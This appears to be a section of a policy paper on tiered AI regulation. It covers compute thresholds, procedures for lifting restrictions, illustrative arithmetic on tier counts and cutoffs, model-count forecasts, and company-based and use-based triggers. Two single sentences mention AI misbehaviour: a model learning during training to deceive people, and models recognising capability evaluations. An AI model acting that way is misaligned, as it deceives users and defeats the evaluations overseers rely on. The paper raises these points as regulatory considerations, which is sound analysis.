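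FRONTIER's July text leaves this choice unresolved. It directs the official to cover the models that present catastrophic risk and to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are mostly a reason to lower the cutoff, but it lets the official only raise it. This limit reassures small developers that an official cannot suddenly bring them under the law, but the law could miss small, efficient models with the abilities that worried Congress.

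### Moving a model down

Tiered systems also need a way to ease or lift restrictions, or outdated ones will accumulate. FRONTIER's emergency orders have the clearest procedure for this. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July version, a provisional order would lapse after 45 days. A final order would lapse after 90 days unless the commerce secretary made a fresh finding that the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the secretary would have to lift it once the developer met them or the risk passed. A developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge the order in court. Anthropic had no comparable procedure in June.

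An expiry date forces officials to justify a restriction again, as automatic declassification does for old secrets. Expiry suits an emergency order better than a permanent tier, because a model's ability to help with weapons does not disappear after 90 days. If a short-staffed agency missed the deadline, a dangerous model could leave its tier without a review.

Some downgrades would happen automatically for reasons unrelated to the hazard. FRONTIER would recheck developers' revenue and spending every month, so a company in financial trouble could drop out of the higher tiers while people were still using its most capable model. It would remain a frontier developer, since that tier has no time limit, but it would no longer be subject to the yearly audits required of large developers.

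Officials who decide downgrades one at a time have the same incentive to be overcautious as officials who mark documents secret. But an AI developer with a profitable model has far more money and motivation to appeal than a historian who wants to read an old file, so appeals will tend to correct overbroad decisions about commercial models. University researchers are less likely to have lawyers, which is a good reason to give them a cheap way to appeal, like the independent appeals proposed for pathogen data.

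FRONTIER would put the burden of proof on the government when it restricts a model in an emergency, whereas the EU puts it on a provider that wants its model out of the systemic-risk tier. The better choice depends partly on whether anyone can reverse a mistake. If a company runs a model on its own computers, a regulator can move the model to a lower tier on fairly weak evidence and move it back up if trouble appears. If the company is about to publish the model's weights online, the regulator needs much stronger evidence, since nobody can recall them.

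## Do more tiers reduce overbroad and underinclusive coverage?

Adding a tier to a law also adds a boundary where regulators can misclassify a model and developers can contest or game the classification. Schauer argues that larger classes produce more errors than smaller ones, which suggests that the extra tier is still worth having. Simple arithmetic supports this up to a point and helps to show where that point is.

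### An illustrative model

Suppose that a regulator could score every AI model's hazard from 0 to 1, that models are spread evenly across this range, and that the ideal burden on each model equals its score. These assumptions are illustrative, and real models surely fit them less neatly.

A law with a single tier puts the same burden, 0.5, on every model. This is far too heavy for the safest models and far too light for the most dangerous ones, and on average it is 0.25 away from the ideal. A law with two tiers can put a burden of 0.25 on the lower half and 0.75 on the upper half, which cuts the average mismatch to 0.125. If there are *k* equal tiers and each carries the burden that suits its midpoint, the average mismatch is

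1 / (4*k*)

or 0.0625 with four tiers. Half of the mismatch is overbroad and half is underinclusive, so extra tiers reduce both errors at once. Moving a single cutoff up or down only trades one for the other.

Real tests are inaccurate, so suppose also that each score is wrong by a random amount of up to 0.1 in either direction. A model exactly on a boundary then has a 50% chance of landing in the wrong tier, and a model 0.1 away has none. The share of models in the wrong tier is

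(*k* − 1) × 0.1 / 2

which is 5% with two tiers and 15% with four. Yet the average mismatch is still lower with four tiers, at about 0.073 compared with 0.128. The misplaced models all lie near a boundary, where the burdens on either side fit them almost equally badly, so each boundary adds only about 0.003 to the average.

| Tiers | Average mismatch with accurate scores | Share in the wrong tier with inaccurate scores | Average mismatch with inaccurate scores | The same, plus a fixed cost of 0.03 per tier |
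|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.25 | 0% | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| **2** | 0.125 | 5% | 0.128 | 0.188 |
| **3** | 0.083 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| **4** | 0.0625 | 15% | 0.073 | 0.193 |
| **10** | 0.025 | 45% | 0.051 | 0.351 |

With ten tiers, nearly half the models are in the wrong one, but the burdens still fit better than with four. An audit that only counted misplaced models would therefore rank these laws in the wrong order. The audits of US secrecy have the same limitation, since they record how often officials chose the wrong mark but little about how much each mistake mattered. Adding tiers beyond ten would hardly help, because the average mismatch levels off just below 0.05 as long as the scores remain inaccurate.

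Most of the improvement comes from the first few tiers. McAfee, in *Coarse Matching*, found something similar for electricity shortages. Under common assumptions about how customers' needs vary, sorting customers into two classes, one served before the other, achieves at least half the benefit of ranking every customer individually, and 75% if needs are spread evenly. The AI illustration also gives 75% if a mismatch twice as large counts as four times as bad.

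McAfee's result fails when a few extreme cases account for most of the benefit. A single line can separate the extreme cases from the middle or the middle from the bottom, but not both, so two classes may achieve almost nothing. AI hazards could well be distributed this way, with thousands of nearly harmless models and a handful that could help to kill many people. Equal tiers would then put most of their boundaries between models that barely differ, and the position of the top cutoff would matter more than the number of tiers.

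### What can cancel the gain

Random errors do little damage in the illustration because they are as likely to raise a score as to lower it. A biased proxy does much more. If every score is 0.2 too low, the average mismatch is 0.165 with two tiers and 0.166 with four, so the extra tiers don't help. If every score is 0.3 too low, four tiers do worse than two (0.228 compared with 0.213), and nearly all the mismatch with four tiers is underinclusive. Finer tiers follow the scores more closely, which is a disadvantage when the scores are all wrong in the same direction.

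Training compute has this kind of bias. As training becomes more efficient, a fixed compute scale increasingly understates what new models can do, and splitting the scale into more tiers would not correct this.

Each tier also adds a fixed burden, because officials have to write its duties, developers have to learn them, and testers have to devise a test for its boundary. If this burden is 0.03 per tier (an invented figure), in the same units as the mismatch, the best number of tiers is three, and ten tiers are worse than one. Louis Kaplow, a law professor at Harvard, examines this trade-off in *A Model of the Optimal Complexity of Legal Rules* (1995). Complex rules can control behavior better, but they take more effort to understand and apply, and some people will choose not to learn them.

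Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, concludes that finer distinctions are most worthwhile when information is easy to obtain and harm varies widely between cases. AI meets the second condition much better than the first. Kaplow gives the example of complicated rules on which roads trucks may use to carry hazardous substances. Most drivers never carry any and can ignore the rules, while the few who do so regularly have good reason to learn them. By the same reasoning, detailed distinctions at the top of an AI regime would burden only a few large developers, who can afford lawyers, while similar detail near the bottom could burden thousands of small ones.

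The case for finer tiers is weaker when developers classify their own models. Kaplow warns that when people report on themselves, finer rules lead some of them to gather information only to decide what to report, without changing how they behave. A developer might pay for extra tests to find an argument for the lower tier, then leave the model unchanged. Disputes can also be wasteful, because a developer may gain much more from winning one than the public gains from a slightly more accurate classification.

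More tiers also put more models near a boundary. In the illustration, 20% of models lie within 0.1 of a boundary when there are two tiers, and 60% when there are four. But crossing a boundary changes the burden by 0.5 with two tiers and by only 0.25 with four. With four tiers, more developers therefore have a reason to contest or game their tier, but each has less to gain. French firms cluster below 50 employees partly because many duties begin at that size. Spreading duties over several cutoffs should weaken the incentive to stay below each one, but it also creates more cutoffs to enforce.

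### Where to put a cutoff

The best place for a cutoff depends on how much each kind of error costs. Let *p* be the probability that a model is hazardous, *C*<sub>o</sub> the cost of burdening a harmless model, and *C*<sub>u</sub> the cost of missing a hazardous one. Imposing the duty has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*<sub>o</sub>, and leaving the model alone has an expected cost of *p* × *C*<sub>u</sub>. The regulator should therefore impose the duty when

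*p* > *C*<sub>o</sub> / (*C*<sub>o</sub> + *C*<sub>u</sub>)

If missing a hazardous model is nine times as bad as burdening a harmless one, the rule should cover any model with at least a 10% chance of being hazardous. Nine out of ten models right at that cutoff are then harmless. The harmless share of all covered models is lower, because those well above the cutoff are more likely to be hazardous. Listing harmless models that a rule covers is therefore not enough to show that it is overbroad. A critic has to argue that regulators underestimate the burden, or that they overestimate the harm from a miss or the chance that the models are hazardous.

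Doctors face the same choice when they are unsure whether a patient is ill. The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out a formula for when to treat that is mathematically the same as the AI formula. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the probability of illness above which to treat as 1 / (1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and *H* is the net harm of treating a healthy one.

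The formula also gives a separate reason for tiers, because each duty has its own cutoff. Suppose registering a model costs its developer $10,000 and, if the model is hazardous, prevents $1 million of harm on average by giving officials early warning. Registration is then worthwhile for any model with at least a 1% chance of being hazardous. If full safeguards cost $10 million and prevent $100 million of harm, they are worthwhile only if that chance is at least 10%. A law with one cutoff would have to apply it to both duties, and it would be wrong for at least one of them.

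In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer allowed for a middle group of patients whom a doctor should test before deciding on treatment. The formulas in a set of course notes, *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds* (Kohn, 2009), can be used to work out the equivalent for AI. Suppose a needless burden counts as a loss of 1, a miss as a loss of 9 and a test as a loss of 0.1, and that the test correctly identifies 90% of hazardous models and 90% of harmless ones.

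| Chance that the model is hazardous | Cheapest response |
|---|---|
| **Below about 2%** | Leave it alone |
| **About 2% to 44%** | Test it, then decide |
| **Above about 44%** | Impose the duty without waiting for a test |

This supports using training compute as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler propose, with a middle tier that mainly requires testing. The usefulness of that tier depends on how well the test detects hazardous models. If it misses half of them, the range in which testing makes sense shrinks to about 4% to 15%, and above 15% the regulator should act without testing. Capability evaluations that stop too early, or that models recognize, give regulators more reason to do so.

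The formula is hard to apply mainly because nobody knows how harmful each kind of error is. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that people differ in how many needless audits they would accept to avoid missing a dangerous company. Some arguments over cutoffs are really about this ratio. A regulator can also count the same risk twice, a mistake Djulbegovic and colleagues describe in medicine. If *p* already includes the chance that someone will use a model in an attack, *C*<sub>u</sub> should be the full damage from an attack. Multiplying the damage by that chance again would understate the harm from a miss and set the cutoff too high.

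Experts' proposals for international agreements differ more on where to put the tiers than on how far apart to space them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which would prohibit training above a set level of compute. The lowest of these limits is 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and the highest is 10<sup>27</sup>, a thousand times as much. Three of the four proposals add a lower tier that requires licensing or monitoring, and in each case it begins at one-hundredth of the compute at which the ban begins.

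### What the model counts show

In 2025, two groups forecast how many AI models would exceed the cutoffs in current law. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected how much computing power would go into training, then divided it among models of different sizes following trends from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

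| Models counted | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| **Above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, total by the end of the year** | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| **Above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, total by the end of the year** | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| **Within a factor of ten of the largest training run, new that year** | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) similarly forecasts about 30 models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by the start of 2027, with a cautious scenario of 10 and an aggressive one of 80. Its forecast for 2030 is more than 200. This paper and Kumar and Manning's both rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be. Kumar and Manning tested their method on counts from 2020 to 2023. Every count fell within their intervals, but they had built the method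 partly on data from those years.

If the medians are about right, a second cutoff would help for only a couple of years. A law with cutoffs at 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would have about 24 models in its top tier at the end of 2026 and roughly 53 in the lower tier, with lighter duties. By the end of 2028, the top tier would hold 81, more than both tiers combined two years earlier. A cutoff tied to the largest training run would keep the number of models covered each year steady, which suits an agency with a fixed staff. However, like other relative definitions of the frontier, it could stop covering dangerous models once rivals overtook them.

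The fixed European cutoff already covers models well behind the frontier. Epoch AI's list of models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which ends around the middle of 2025, ranges from Inflection-2, at the cutoff, to Grok-3, at 46 times the cutoff. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports a recommendation to raise the cutoff to 10<sup>26</sup>. By Kumar and Manning's median estimates, this would exclude about two thirds of the models covered at the end of 2026. It would also exclude GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI puts at 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and which was among OpenAI's most capable models when it came out.

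Outsiders cannot say exactly which models are above the cutoff. Besides the 33 on its list, Epoch AI found 22 that were probably below the cutoff but could not be confidently ruled out. Many developers do not publish their training compute, so Epoch AI sometimes estimates it from benchmark scores, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. This is a smaller problem for regulators, who can demand the real figures.

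### Capable models below the cutoffs

Compute thresholds can also miss capable small models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of OpenAI's o3-mini, which matched the larger o1 in mathematics and coding a few months after o1 came out. They think it unlikely that o3-mini exceeded 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and Epoch AI believes it was probably below 10<sup>25</sup>. OpenAI has not published the figure. Skill at mathematics and coding doesn't prove that o3-mini was dangerous, so the example is stronger evidence that compute thresholds miss capable models than that they miss dangerous ones.

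Developers have several other ways to get strong abilities from a modest training run. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who list fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and spending more computing power while the model is in use. None of the legal regimes the paper compares imposes a duty based on computing power spent during use.

A lower compute cutoff would catch some of these models, along with a great deal of ordinary work. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compared the computing power used by several harmful campaigns with that used by typical business and academic projects. Someone could generate hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content with the computing power that a single academic experiment requires. A cutoff low enough to stop that campaign would also stop the experiment. Adding compute tiers can't separate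 the two because they use the same amount of computing power, so a regulator would need other information, such as who is doing the work or why.

None of these sources compares a graded AI rule with a single cutoff, and no known study does. The forecasts give the number of models above a cutoff, but not how many of those are dangerous or how many dangerous models fall below it, so neither error rate can be calculated from them. A useful comparison would apply both kinds of rule to the same models and check the results against independent tests of how dangerous the models are. Until someone does that, the case for more tiers rests on arithmetic like the illustration above and on experience in other fields.

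### Leaving the decision until later

A law could avoid cutoffs by setting a general standard. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), Kaplow distinguishes rules, whose content officials decide in advance, from standards, whose content a court or agency supplies after someone has acted. A rule might list the substances that a factory may not release into a river, while a standard might forbid releasing hazardous ones. Rules usually cost more to write and standards cost more to interpret and apply, so a rule is the better choice when it will settle many similar cases.

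A standard suits frontier AI because there are few cases and they change quickly. SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024, included one that would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid causing mass casualties or more than $500 million of damage. The bill applied this duty only to models above a compute cutoff, but a law could apply it to every developer. The duty would then cover o3-mini or a small model that predicts how viruses mutate, and developers could not avoid it by training with slightly less compute.

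A standard also produces coverage errors, though they are harder to see. Kaplow explains that when finding out what the law requires is expensive, people with little to gain may give up a harmless activity, while those with a lot to gain may go ahead without checking. A university group might abandon a safe biology model for fear of a lawsuit, while a start-up racing for investment ignores the risk. A court can correct the start-up only afterwards, when damages would do little to remedy a harm such as a pandemic.

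Developers in the United States already face a version of this standard, because negligence law generally requires reasonable care. The advocacy group ARI still objects, in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks of frontier AI. A safety standard that officials could enforce before an accident would address that objection better than a lawsuit would, but officials would have to decide in advance what "adequate" means, which would begin to turn the standard into a rule.

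Rules can also be more finely tailored than standards. Kaplow notes that tax codes draw far more distinctions than a jury would if simply asked what a person should pay. How many distinctions the law draws and when it draws them are separate choices, so lawmakers can combine a standard with tiers, as SB 1047 did when it reserved its duty of care for the largest models.

### Regulating companies instead of models

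Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage on the developer's size. Their sample law covers any organization that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms work at the frontier. The upper tiers of the FRONTIER Act also depend on spending, but only in combination with revenue and a compute cutoff.

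Their best argument is that some dangers do not come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Models can also be more dangerous together than alone. One might be a very capable agent with no knowledge of dangerous biology, and another might have that knowledge but little ability to act. A law that graded them separately could put both in a low tier. A law that covered the company could require it to assess what the models can do together.

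A company trigger also removes the need to decide when an updated model counts as a new one. The developer could regularly report any dangerous abilities it had found in any of its systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a trigger based directly on dangerous abilities would give developers a reason not to look for them. This is a serious objection to capability tiers, unless the law also requires testing or allows outsiders to do it. A spending trigger does not create that incentive, because a company's duties stay the same whatever its tests find.

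Banks are their main precedent. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because its maker's later actions rarely make it more dangerous once it has left the factory, but they supervise banks because a bank's conduct can make a safe financial product risky overnight. AI models that run on their developers' computers are more like the financial product. A model that anyone can download is closer to the drug, although users can alter it in ways that patients cannot alter a pill. Supervising the developer has little effect once copies are in circulation.

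Spending is still a proxy, with errors in both directions. A company above $1 billion would have duties even if all its spending went to models that were far from dangerous, while the start-up with the virus model would have none. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect companies to change more slowly than models, so the trigger should need fewer revisions, and they think regulators would easily notice a frontier company that split itself up. They are more worried that dangerous abilities will spread to many smaller developers. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a model that costs $1 billion today would cost about $111 million in two years. They admit they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier, and suggest heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure.

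### Attaching duties to uses

Duties can instead depend on what someone does with a model, as they do for high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act. This is the closest AI equivalent to Solove's proposal to match privacy protections to the harm that comes from using data. Use-based duties work best when the danger comes from the setting, as in hiring, where even a small model can do serious harm.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that laws based on how AI is used can easily become overbroad. Their example is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required written risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affected people's access to jobs, loans and other important services. The bill counted any choice with a material effect as a decision, so an employer that advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment because the site's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. This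 is their reading of a bill that never took effect in that form, and they accept that a court might have rejected such a result as absurd. But appliedAI could not classify 40% of its examples under the planned AI Act, which suggests that unclear boundaries are a real problem for laws of this kind.

Such laws are also underinclusive because they miss dangers that arise before anyone uses a product. A model could learn during training to deceive people, and a business that later buys access to it would be unlikely to notice. Legislators also have to foresee which uses will matter. A duty on users, such as filing an impact assessment, is least effective against attackers seeking weapons, who will ignore it and could cause the most harm.

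### Combining triggers

These approaches can be combined, and Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss laws that pair a company test with a model test. The coverage of such a law depends heavily on whether a developer has to meet both tests or only one. Suppose each test catches 80% of hazardous developers and 10% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent.

| Trigger | Hazardous developers covered | Harmless developers covered |
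|---|---|---|
| **One test alone** | 80% | 10% |
| **Either of two tests** | 96% | 19% |
| **Both tests together** | 64% | 1% |

California, New York and Illinois require a developer to meet both a compute test and a revenue test for their upper tier, so a well-funded start-up with little revenue stays in the lower tier. A law that requires both tests is narrower than one that accepts either.

Whether a law should cover developers that meet either test or only those that meet both depends on how common hazardous developers are and how harmful a miss is. If a miss is nine times as harmful as a needless burden and 100 of 1,000 developers are hazardous, covering those that meet either test does less total harm, at 207 compared with 333 for requiring both (counting each needless burden as 1). If only 50 are hazardous, requiring both does less harm, at about 172 compared with 199. A legislature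 that chose correctly between "and" and "or" might therefore need to change the word later, as dangerous abilities spread.
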